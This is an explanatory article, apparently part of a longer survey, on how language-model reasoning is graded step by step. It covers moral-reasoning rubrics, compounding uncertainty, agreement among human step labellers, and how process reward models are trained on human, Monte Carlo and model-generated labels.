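When grading directly, the models passed at least 95% of the good segments but caught only 4% to 23% of the bad ones. The link method caught 51% to 64% of the bad segments, which is why balanced F1 rose so much, but it passed only 52% to 59% of the good ones. A coin toss would score 0.50 on both measures, so the method mostly replaced accepting too many bad segments with rejecting many good ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, grading directly, had a balanced F1 of 0.56 and a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the highest in the study.

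On olympiad proofs, the method helped the two models that were poor direct graders and slightly hurt the two better ones. It also rejected segments for different reasons in mathematics and medicine. Orphans and unsupported segments were about equally common in mathematics, but in medicine 38% to 46% of segments were orphans and only 6% to 10% were unsupported. Kohli and colleagues conclude that clinical traces tend to contain plausible claims that are not tied to the case.

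Another possible explanation is that some orphans had good support, which the program discarded in the third stage of the method. Clinical evidence usually makes a claim plausible without establishing it, so its links tend to get the label "implied". The program drops these links when they are long. Because the case description is always segment 1, a claim from the fourth segment on gets no credit for being made plausible by the case description alone. This affects the claim that an emergency was unlikely, which was segment 5.

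The method also uses a different criterion from the physicians, who judged whether a segment was clinically right. It checks only whether a segment is supported within the text, so if a trace begins with a false claim and the reasoning from it is good, the later segments can all pass.

### Written criteria for moral arguments

Ethics is harder still, because people who reason well can disagree about the conclusion. *MoReBench* (2025) tests models on 1,000 moral dilemmas. Some are everyday questions, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system acting on its own has to make the decision, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

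Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the grading criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma and 23,018 in all. Each criterion covers one point and applies to one dilemma. The writers sorted the criteria into five groups:

- identifying the relevant considerations
- reasoning clearly
- explaining how the considerations bear on each other
- giving helpful advice
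- avoiding harmful or illegal advice

They also gave each criterion a weight, from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically damaging). A second expert then reviewed the list and could change it. A language model checks which criteria a trace meets, and the weights determine the score. The score is for the whole trace, so it shows whether an important consideration is present but does not grade each step.

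To test whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers had experts write strong arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. A second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a gap that chance could easily produce. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result shows that criteria can reward good reasoning without favouring a particular answer.

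The researchers then graded traces from fourteen language models. By the published figures for each model, the traces met an average of 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48% of those on explaining how considerations bear on each other, though the paper's text gives lower averages of 77.5% and 41.5%. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace left out the possibility that players who relied too heavily on the tutor would think less for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament. Scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict scores on *MoReBench*, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22.

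Some of the differences between models probably reflect how much they write. Smaller models often score higher than larger ones from the same family, and the researchers suggest this is because the smaller models spell out more of their reasoning. A longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion. For closed models such as GPT-5, the researchers often had only a summary of the trace, which may leave out considerations from the full version.

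In a further 150 examples, the model must reason within a particular moral theory. Models averaged 66% on Kant's ethics of duty and 65% on Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges each act by its effect on total happiness. They averaged 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% on Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. Because the theory is fixed in advance, a grader who doesn't accept it can still judge whether a step follows from it.

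### How doubt builds up along a chain

Once a step can pass without being certain, a trace can become doubtful although all its steps are good. Suppose a model investigates a broken pump:

1. The vibration readings mean that a bearing is worn.
2. The bearing wore because it lost lubricant.
3. The lubricant escaped through a damaged seal.
4. The seal was damaged by a manufacturing defect.
5. The other pumps from the same batch have the defect too.

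Let each inference hold with probability 0.9, given that the ones before it hold. A grader who passes anything above 0.8 will pass all five. The probability that the chain holds as far as each step is:

0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59

So the chance that all five inferences hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A company that recalled the whole batch because of this argument would be taking a larger risk than the five passing grades suggest.

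Multiplying is correct here even if the inferences aren't independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier inferences hold. A common mistake is to multiply probabilities that don't make this assumption. Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of succeeding in its trial, and a 90% chance of approval if it succeeds but no chance if it fails. Its overall chance of approval is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Multiplying the 60% by this 54% would give 32%, which counts the risk of a failed trial twice.

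Even without knowing how the claims are related, we can put a lower limit on a conclusion's probability. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, defines a claim's uncertainty as 1 minus its probability. She explains the philosopher Ernest Adams's result that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. She pictures two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lying lengthwise in a box of length 1. The matches must overlap by at least 0.7, and likewise two claims with those probabilities have at least a 0.7 probability of both being true. If five premises each have a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 0.5, so a conclusion that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.5.

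The guarantee gets weaker as premises are added. In a lottery with a million tickets, "ticket 1 will lose" is almost certain, and so is the same claim about each of the others. Together these claims entail that no ticket will win, which is false. A grader who checked each premise separately would have no reason to reject any.

The 59% for the pump is the probability that the argument works, but the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. The other pumps could have faulty seals even though this one broke for another reason. If the conclusion is true in half the cases where the argument fails, its probability is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 80%.

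Weiqiu You and colleagues built a grader that accounts for accumulated doubt. A language model estimates how strongly the premises support the first step, and the program keeps that step with the estimated probability. It judges the next step using only the premises and the steps it has kept, and continues to the end of the trace. After many runs, it averages the scores for each step. For the pump, the averages would approach the five figures above if each step had no support without the one before it. They call the result a measure of "soundness", but the grader does not check whether the starting premises are true.

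The method did very well on artificial logic puzzles in which one missing rule undermined everything after it. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, it scored at least 0.89 on F1 (averaged over good and bad steps) for chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On two sets of more natural reasoning it scored 0.64 and 0.71, and the best alternatives scored 0.64 and 0.70. You et al. note that errors spread less in this reasoning and that the human labels don't always record when they do. The method's statistical guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of runs, so more runs won't help if the language model outputs 0.9 where 0.6 would be right.

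Unlike the steps in a chain, separate lines of evidence can strongly support a conclusion even when each is weak. Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable* quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wanted philosophical reasoning to be like a cable, whose many fibres can each be slender. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia before the examination. The physician then finds a fever, crackling sounds in the lungs and a low oxygen level, each three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the findings are independent apart from their link to the disease, together they raise the odds of pneumonia from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87%. Any one of them alone would have raised the probability only to 43%. If one of the three turns out to be a mistake, the probability is still 69%.

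If a grader multiplied the strengths of these findings as if each depended on the one before, every new piece of evidence would make the diagnosis look weaker. Treating findings as independent when they aren't makes the diagnosis look better supported than it is. Three notes that record a fever are little more evidence than one if two of them were copied from the first. A grader therefore has to know how the steps fit together before combining their grades, and a list of passes doesn't contain that information.

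### Whether such grades are more than opinion

People who disagree about a step in a proof can look for a counterexample, but there is no equally decisive test for whether a step is "clinically defensible". A sceptic could say the grade reflects only what the grader would have concluded.

Written criteria make the disagreement more specific, because a rater using the key for a clinical case has to identify the requirement that the response failed and the words that failed it. In *MoReBench*, two experts separately judged whether traces met the criteria. Their agreement was far above chance (kappa = 0.75), so their verdicts depended on more than personal taste. Opposite conclusions also received similar scores, which counts against the sceptic, since graders who merely rewarded their own views would probably have favoured one side.

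Legal standards constrain judgement in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that distinguishes a precedent must keep all the factors in the old ruling, and its new ruling must still give the right result in the earlier case. In the trust example, the court can make an exception for recipients who have taken on a loan, but it must still consider whether the recipient paid. A grader can check a legal argument against these two conditions without having a view on who should win.

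The objection applies more strongly to the criteria themselves. The kappa of 0.75 measures agreement about whether a trace met criteria that someone else had already chosen and weighted. A second expert reviewed each list but worked from the first expert's version, so the two opinions were not independent. About 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and philosophers trained elsewhere might have chosen different criteria or weights.

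Shared standards also help only to the extent that physicians or lawyers apply them consistently, and a whole profession can be wrong. In the 1970s, most physicians would have accepted a step that attributed a stomach ulcer to stress and excess acid. Researchers later showed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. A grader who passed the step at the time would have applied the standard correctly, and other graders would have agreed.

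## How reliable human step labels are

Researchers usually test an automated grader by comparing its grades with human labels, so mistakes in the labels make the test less accurate. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a grader that judges every step correctly will score 95%, and one that repeats the raters' mistakes can score higher. How far to trust such a test depends on who the raters were, what they could see and how often they agreed.

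For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, then discarded the labels used only for quality control and those from tasks that a rater couldn't complete. In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the dataset, new raters began with 30 test problems for which the researchers had marked the steps that someone could reasonably call incorrect. Only raters who matched these labels at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers mixed another 10 to 20 test problems into each of ten rounds of work, removed raters whose quality dropped too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

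The 75% was an entry requirement, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the finished labels. With only 30 problems, it was also a loose filter. If each problem counts as one match or mismatch, a rater who matches the researchers 65% of the time in the long run would still pass about 12% of the time.

The PRM800K raters saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. Seeing the answer could help a rater who had misunderstood the problem, but it also told raters whether there was a mistake to find. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase were correct, because the researchers chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly. A rater who knows the answer is wrong will keep looking for the error, and one who sees a right answer may read less carefully. Someone grading without an answer key doesn't have this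 information, so PRM800K doesn't measure how well people label steps without one.

### Engineers labelling the same solutions

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) measured agreement much more directly in *EngTrace*. Their benchmark consists of engineering problems generated by code, which also calculates every intermediate quantity. To check their automatic scoring, they recruited fifteen experts, three for each of five branches of engineering, to label 300 solutions from five language models. The three experts in each branch labelled the same solutions, without being told which model had written them. They marked each step as correct, correct by another method, incorrect or not a claim, and also judged the intermediate quantities and the final answer.

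Agreement was 0.781 on steps, 0.880 on the intermediate quantities and 0.966 on the final answers. These figures are Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters that uses the share of rater pairs who agree. A final answer is usually a number that an expert can compare with a known value. To label a step, the expert must also decide whether it makes a claim, whether an unfamiliar method is legitimate and whether a rounded figure is close enough.

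Each expert later labelled seven of the solutions again without seeing the earlier labels. Each expert's two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.828, only slightly above the 0.781 between different experts. If the experts had disagreed mainly because they held different but stable standards, each would have agreed with their own earlier labels almost perfectly. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from each expert's own inconsistency. The comparison is rough, because the two figures use different versions of kappa and the experts may have remembered some of their earlier labels.

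In a separate exercise, three experts read each of 137 wrong answers and named the type of error, agreeing with a kappa of 0.912. This task required less judgment, because the set contained only wrong answers and each expert chose the first applicable category on a fixed list.

### Physicians and law students

Agreement among physicians was lower. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with correct answers to medical questions and had language models insert errors, such as skipping a safety check or inventing a test result. One altered trace contains an invented result for AFP, a protein that some tumours release. Later steps depend on that result, yet the final diagnosis is correct. Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the traces and the labels that the system proposed for each step.

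Two physicians each gave initial labels for 1,000 of the traces without seeing each other's work. They agreed on 84.7% of the 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.691. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 50% of steps by chance, so "correct" and "incorrect" labels must have been almost equally common. The kappa means that the physicians disagreed about 69% less often than they would have by chance. Both saw the same proposed labels, which probably made agreement easier.

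Two studies of legal reasoning give very different figures for the reliability of human step labels. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, three annotators separately labelled ten traces about American civil procedure, with pairwise kappas from 0.783 to 0.862. The traces came from the smallest model in the study, which made many errors, and the annotators were told to check their labels against expert answers. Even with that help, a trace of about five steps took 30 to 60 minutes to label. Agreement may be lower on a stronger model's subtler mistakes, or on questions without an expert answer.

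Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 assess cases about freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks four questions in such a case:

- whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression
- whether the law allowed the interference
- whether it had a legitimate aim
- whether it was necessary in a democratic society

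Three senior law students, who had the court's assessment for comparison, recorded whether each of the four steps was present in the model's responses. Their raw agreement was 97%, but their kappa was only 0.14. The labels don't measure whether a step was valid, so a response could contain all four steps even if each was badly argued.

### How 97% agreement can give a kappa of 0.14

The students labelled 60 responses with four steps each, or 240 steps, and split on eleven of them. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one pair agrees and two pairs disagree. That makes 22 disagreements among 720 pairs, so pairwise agreement was 96.9%. Putting this figure and the kappa into the formula gives the agreement expected by chance, e:

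0.14 = (0.969 − e) / (1 − e), so e ≈ 0.965

If a share p of all labels is "present", two labels drawn at random match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.965 when p is about 98%. The students marked almost every step as present, so chance alone would have produced nearly all of the agreement.

The students marked a step as missing in only 13 of the 720 labels, or about 1.8%. Since they split on eleven steps, one student must have marked the step missing in nine of those cases and two students in the other two. The three students therefore never all agreed that a step was missing. When one student marked a step missing, the chance that another given student had done the same was just 15%, compared with 98% for steps marked present.

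Kappa can change greatly with the balance of labels even when raw agreement stays the same. In the table, pairwise agreement is fixed at 96.9% while the share of steps marked present varies. The last column shows Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure whose estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided.

| Share marked present | Agreement expected by kappa | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
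| 50% | 50% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.14 | 0.97 |

Raina and colleagues call their low kappa an artefact of the lopsided labels. They are right that it doesn't show carelessness, and the students agreed that GPT-5.4 usually includes all four steps, which is well supported. But the low kappa also reflects a real limitation, because the labels give almost no evidence that the students could reliably identify a missing step. A grader trained to find missing steps would have thirteen labels to learn from, and in most cases both of the other students disagreed with the label.

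With so few examples, the kappa is also unstable. If all three students had marked one more step as missing, it would have risen from 0.14 to 0.30. The students may also have disagreed because it can be unclear whether a step is present. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, one response discussed lawfulness only briefly and confused it with the question of a legitimate aim. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the lawfulness step was there.

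AC1 doesn't solve the problem, because it can be high even if raters never agree on where the errors are. If two raters each reject five steps out of 100, with no step in common, AC1 is 0.89. Gull and colleagues used AC1 when experts approved or rejected the templates that generate their problems. Because the experts approved nearly all of the templates, AC1 was 0.914 while kappa was 0.589. Reporting agreement separately for passed and rejected steps, as with the 98% and 15% above, avoids both misleading summaries.

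### A proof that divided mathematicians

More careful labelling would not remove every disagreement, because experts can apply different standards to the same argument. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof. The argument starts from the rule for integrating powers of x, which fails for 1/x because it would mean dividing by zero. It then lets the power approach −1 and obtains the correct integral, ln x. The argument is weak where it moves a limit through an integral without justification.

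Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the proof and the rest rejected it, so two of them picked at random would agree only about six times in ten. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it still did so after reading an objection from other mathematicians.

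They probably saw the missing justification as something a proof at this level may leave out, since more of them should have changed their minds if they had merely overlooked it. Asking them to label the proof again would probably produce the same split. A marking scheme could settle this by stating whether a proof must justify such a move, but the labels would then measure validity by the scheme's standard, which a quarter of these mathematicians might not share.

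### How label errors add up over a trace

Even a small error rate matters when a trace has many steps. If each label has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 labels on a 20-step trace are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table gives this chance for other trace lengths and label accuracies.

| Accuracy of each label | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
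|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

To have a 95% chance of labelling all 20 steps correctly, a rater would need to be right 99.7% of the time on each.

The effect of labeling errors depends on how the labels are used. Suppose one failed step is enough to reject a trace, and raters mislabel 5% of steps, both valid and invalid. They will then reject 64% of 20-step traces in which every step is valid. They will also reject almost every trace with one invalid step, but often for the wrong reason. If the only error is at step 11, a rater locates it correctly only by passing the ten valid steps before it and then failing step 11, which happens 0.95¹¹, or 57%, of the time. This is a serious problem for datasets that record only the position of the first error.

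Real mistakes often cluster instead of occurring independently. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has 70 cases built from the records of patients who had repeated brain scans. Each case has six steps, which begin with locating the abnormality, include describing how it changed between scans, and end with a synthesis. To check that the cases were answerable, a board-certified physician worked through ten of them in multiple-choice form.

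The physician answered 91.7% of the steps correctly and got all six right in eight of the ten cases, so all five wrong answers were in the other two. If the errors had been independent, only about 59% of cases would have been entirely correct. Ten cases are too few to measure clustering precisely, but the pattern is plausible, since someone who misreads an early scan is likely to misjudge the changes that follow. When errors cluster, more traces are entirely correct, but the flawed ones contain several errors each.

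Having several people label each step helps if their mistakes are independent. If three raters are each right on 95% of steps, the majority is right on 99.3% of steps and labels every step of a 20-step trace correctly 86% of the time. If each rater is still right on 95% of steps, but all three are wrong about the same 2% and only their other errors are independent, the majority labels the whole trace correctly only 63% of the time.

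### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Raters with the same training may share a misconception. Suppose a trace goes from x² = 5x to x = 5, which loses the solution x = 0. If all three raters learned to cancel the x without checking whether it could be zero, they will all pass the step, and their shared error will raise the measured agreement.

Proposed labels can have a similar effect, making less careful reviewers look more reliable because they agree more often. Suppose a system proposes wrong labels for 10% of steps, and two physicians review its labels separately without ever changing a correct one. If each physician catches half of the wrong labels, they agree on 95% of steps and each is right on 95%. If each catches only one in ten, they agree on 98% but each is right on only 91%.

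This effect may have influenced the agreement figures from Zheng and colleagues, because a proposal that a physician accepted as accurate counted as that physician's labels. Having some physicians label the same traces without proposals would show how large the effect is.

The researchers also let language models overrule physicians. A physician's correction to a trace or its labels took effect only if at least two of three models supported it. The researchers dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate traces because the corrections failed this vote. Some of those corrections may have been wrong, but the rule also removed any mistakes that physicians caught and most of the models missed, which a test of model graders needs to include.

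Even so, the physicians' work improved the labels. A PRM trained on reviewed labels found 76.7% of the wrong steps in the test set, compared with 70.1% for one trained without the review. It also wrongly flagged errors in 2.1% of the correct traces, down from 5.6%. Part of this gain may come from the PRM learning the physicians' conventions, since physicians had also reviewed the test labels.

Agreement can also mislead when the raters are language models. Raina and colleagues had three models score how comprehensively each response handled the four legal steps. The models agreed with each other much more than the students did (alpha = 0.41 versus 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that the models share a pattern that differs from human judgement. But noise in the students' scores must account for some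 of the weak correlation, because with an alpha of 0.09, even a grader who knew the true quality of every step would correlate with the students' average at only about 0.5.

Blind relabelling can expose lapses such as hitting the wrong key or losing concentration, because the rater will probably give a different label the second time. It won't expose a false belief, because the rater will apply the same belief again. Adjudication, in which raters reconsider the steps they disagreed on, can correct a mistake that at least one of them avoided. The three experts in *EngTrace* adjudicated 255 steps without seeing who had given which label. They would not have reviewed an invalid step that all three had passed.

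The same experts also had to write a reason for each of their 1,042 "incorrect" labels, but not for the steps they passed. Having to give a reason makes it harder to reject a step on a vague suspicion, so the procedure guards better against wrongly rejecting steps than against wrongly accepting them.

Planted errors measure reviewers' accuracy directly, because the researchers know the right label. When experts reviewed the templates for Gull and colleagues, each set of 30 included four extra templates with deliberate defects. All fifteen experts rejected all four in their set. They also solved one problem from each template by hand before seeing the reference solution, which protects against accepting a derivation just because it looks plausible. Of the 504 results that could be compared, 459 were within 1% of the reference value.

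Planted errors can only include mistakes that the researchers thought of. Reviewers with different weaknesses may find other mistakes. Three language models first screened the 150 templates and passed 147. In the first round of expert review, a majority of the experts then rejected 15 of those 147.

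## What a process reward model's score means without an answer key

Human raters cannot label every solution that models write, so researchers train PRMs to predict what the labels would be. A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to output, after the last token of each step, the probability r that the step is correct. If y is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for a step labelled incorrect, training reduces this quantity, added up over the labelled steps:

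loss = −[y × log r + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)]

For a step labelled correct, the loss is 0.11 when r is 0.9 and 2.30 when r is 0.1. The PRM therefore learns to output high values for steps that resemble the ones labelled correct. The formula includes no test of whether a step is logically valid. The score predicts a label, so its meaning depends on where the labels came from.

Once trained, a PRM can score a diagnosis or a legal brief without an answer key. But most cheap ways of producing its training labels need one, and the others must use a model's own judgments as labels.

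### Turning step scores into one score

Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is accurate given the steps before it. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the lowest step score instead.

Multiplying the step scores can rank solutions differently from taking their minimum. Suppose one solution has four steps that each score 0.9, and another has three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.75. The second has the higher product (0.73 against 0.66), but the first has the higher minimum (0.9 against 0.75). Each mild doubt lowers the product, whereas the minimum depends only on the weakest step. In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, the choice made little difference.

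The main result of "Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023) is now mostly of historical interest. Its process reward model (PRM) chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. That was better than taking the most common answer or using a model trained only on outcome labels. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the most common answer. These figures show that step labels help to find right answers, but not that the step scores were right, because a solution with a faulty step and a correct answer counted as a success.

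### Labelling steps by trying to finish the solution

Wang and colleagues wanted step labels without human raters. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated it by a Monte Carlo method, which means by repeated random sampling. A language model, the "completer", receives the question and the solution up to a given step, and finishes the solution N times. If a* is the known answer, the step can get either of two labels:

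soft label = (number of continuations that reach a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches a*, otherwise 0

They used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on the hard labels, with about 440,000 solutions in all.

The whole numbers from 1 to 40 add up to 820. One solution starts with 1 + 2 = 3 and adds the numbers one at a time. This step is valid, but it leaves 38 more additions, and the completer makes a mistake in seven of its eight attempts to finish. Another solution starts with the false statement that the numbers form 20 pairs that each add up to 40, when each pair actually adds up to 41. In six of eight attempts, the completer writes out a pair, uses the correct total and gets 20 × 41 = 820. In the other two, it keeps the 40 and gets 800.

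| First step | Valid? | Continuations that reach 820 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers one at a time | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| There are 20 pairs that each add up to 40 | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |

The hard labels are the same for both steps, and the soft label is much higher for the invalid one. A cutoff of one half on the soft labels would pass the invalid step and fail the valid one. The soft labels are still good estimates of what they measure, which is how likely this completer is to reach 820 from each step. It is more likely to get there from the false claim about pairs than from the valid addition.

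A Monte Carlo label therefore measures the chance that a particular model will reach the correct answer from a particular step. The label changes if a different model completes the solution, even though the step's validity stays the same. Computing the label also requires the known correct answer, a*. The question of who should get the last intensive-care bed has no such answer, so there would be no way to count how many completions were correct.

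More sampling makes the soft label a better estimate of the chance of success, but it can make the hard label a worse measure of validity. If the completer recovers from a certain error 20% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds, so that the invalid step passes, is 59% with four continuations, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen. A valid step can also get a 0 on a hard problem. If the completer succeeds from that step only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that eight attempts will all fail.

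Wang and colleagues saw signs of this. They labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and found that hard labels from four continuations were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell when they used more continuations, and they attributed the drop to false positives. Because they checked only 160 steps, the 86% figure could easily be off by five points.

Harder problems gave much lower figures. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used seven models to produce the continuations and found that the hard labels matched the human labels in PRM800K 61% to 67% of the time. Larger models didn't help. Labels were 63% accurate with a general-purpose model of 32 billion parameters and 66% accurate with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion. A stronger model fails less often after a valid step, but it may also recover more often from an invalid one.

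### What PRMs learn from these labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family separately on labels from Monte Carlo sampling, a larger language model and human raters, then tested the resulting PRMs in two ways. On ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions with human labels, the PRM must find the first error or conclude that there is none. Its score is the F1, or harmonic mean, of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. In the best-of-eight test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions to each problem and succeeds if that solution's final answer is right.

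| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human raters (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though its dataset was the smallest. Its advantage was greatest on hard problems, although the human labels came only from an easier set. On olympiad-level problems, it found the first error in 30% of flawed solutions and passed 86% of error-free ones. The PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo labels found the first error in 12% of flawed solutions and passed 54% of error-free ones.

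In the best-of-eight test, however, the new Monte Carlo labels came out slightly ahead and the human labels fell behind. No PRM in the table beat the 66.2% from taking the most common answer.

Gadetsky and colleagues later ran a similar test with ten PRMs, on solutions from one mathematics model. Accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. Two of the PRMs differed by only 0.6 points in accuracy, although their ProcessBench F1 scores are 28 and 74. How well a PRM picks right answers is therefore a very weak test of whether it can recognise a bad step, although many papers rely on it.

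The weakness of Monte Carlo labels is most obvious in solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. If the original solution recovered from its error, other continuations from the faulty step probably will too, so the step is labeled correct. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions among its olympiad-level problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels caught the error in 1% of them, compared with 28% for the PRM trained on human labels. Someone without an answer key needs a grader that catches these errors, because the final answer doesn't reveal them.

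Zhang and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo labels train a value model, which predicts eventual success, although they wanted a model that checks the current step. This also changes how the scores should be combined. Suppose the chance of reaching the right answer is 0.6 after each of the first two steps, then 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0. The product is 0.23, even though the solution is certain to be right, because multiplying repeatedly counts early uncertainty that later steps have removed. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last score worked best, while the product or the minimum worked better for the other PRMs. But the last step usually contains the answer, so a user who relies on its score is again predicting the outcome.

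They improved the labels by keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language model agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it matched one trained on all the language model's labels. Their final PRMs, trained on 1.5 million filtered solutions, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench and caught 56% and 65% of the errors in the 259 solutions with right answers. Requiring agreement filters out some of each source's mistakes, because a language model may reject a false step even when continuations from it still reach the right answer. An error will still pass if the language model misses it and the continuations reach the right answer anyway.

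*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* corrects its training labels in two stages. The first, the filter for self-corrections described earlier, raised label accuracy to between 67% and 71%. In the second, a PRM trained on these labels scores every step again. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again on the revised data. The threshold shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds.

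On ProcessBench, F1 rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after filtering and 57.4 after the rounds of revision. One test solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave this step 89 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 36. In another solution, a correct conversion from base 3 scored 40 with the raw-label PRM and 89 with the final PRM.

The revision stage treats a label as probably wrong when the PRM strongly disagrees with it. This was evidently right often enough to help here, but it is risky when about three in ten labels are already wrong, because a PRM that has learned a systematic mistake will overwrite correct labels with it. The evidence that this didn't happen on balance is the improvement on ProcessBench, which has human labels. The method also still needs an answer key for its continuations.

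### Replacing the key with a model's repeated verdicts

In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs without human labels or known answers. One language model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, the verifier, checked each solution sixteen times using only its own reasoning, and the majority verdict on each step became that step's label. For each solution, the researchers picked one written check that matched the majority on every step, and they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to produce checks like these.

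The PRM trained on votes across sixteen checks scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while one trained on single checks scored 63.9. A PRM trained on checks by a verifier that could see the correct answer scored 66.4. In this test, voting helped about as much as the answer key, although combining the two might have helped further.

Majority voting over repeated checks corrects errors the verifier makes occasionally on a step, but reinforces errors it makes most of the time. Suppose the verifier checks a step fifteen times, an odd number to avoid ties, and each check is independent given the step. If each check is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time. If each check is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 21% of the time. At 10%, voting gives the step the wrong label almost every time.

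All sixteen checks come from the same model, so they can share a misconception, and nothing in the method stops the PRM from learning it as true. Rahman and colleagues also tried having the verifier criticise and revise its own check. This helped less than voting and has the same limitation.

The good result on ProcessBench means that the verifier's habitual errors in mathematics were not common enough to cancel the gains. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only on mathematics, although they aim to reach fields where correctness can't be checked objectively. They chose mathematics because it let them measure the accuracy of the labels. In medicine or ethics, a model may have many more stable misconceptions, and high agreement among its checks would look the same whether they were right or wrong.

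### Scoring error positions by a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM also does without an answer key, and it doesn't ask for written verdicts either. They place a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself. A language model then reads the marked text, and the researchers record how likely it was to produce each sign. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of a plus after each step, the score for a first error at step j is:

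score(j) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − pⱼ)

For a solution in three steps, suppose the probabilities of a plus are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. Leaving out the logarithms, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Supposed first error | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.11 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.25 |

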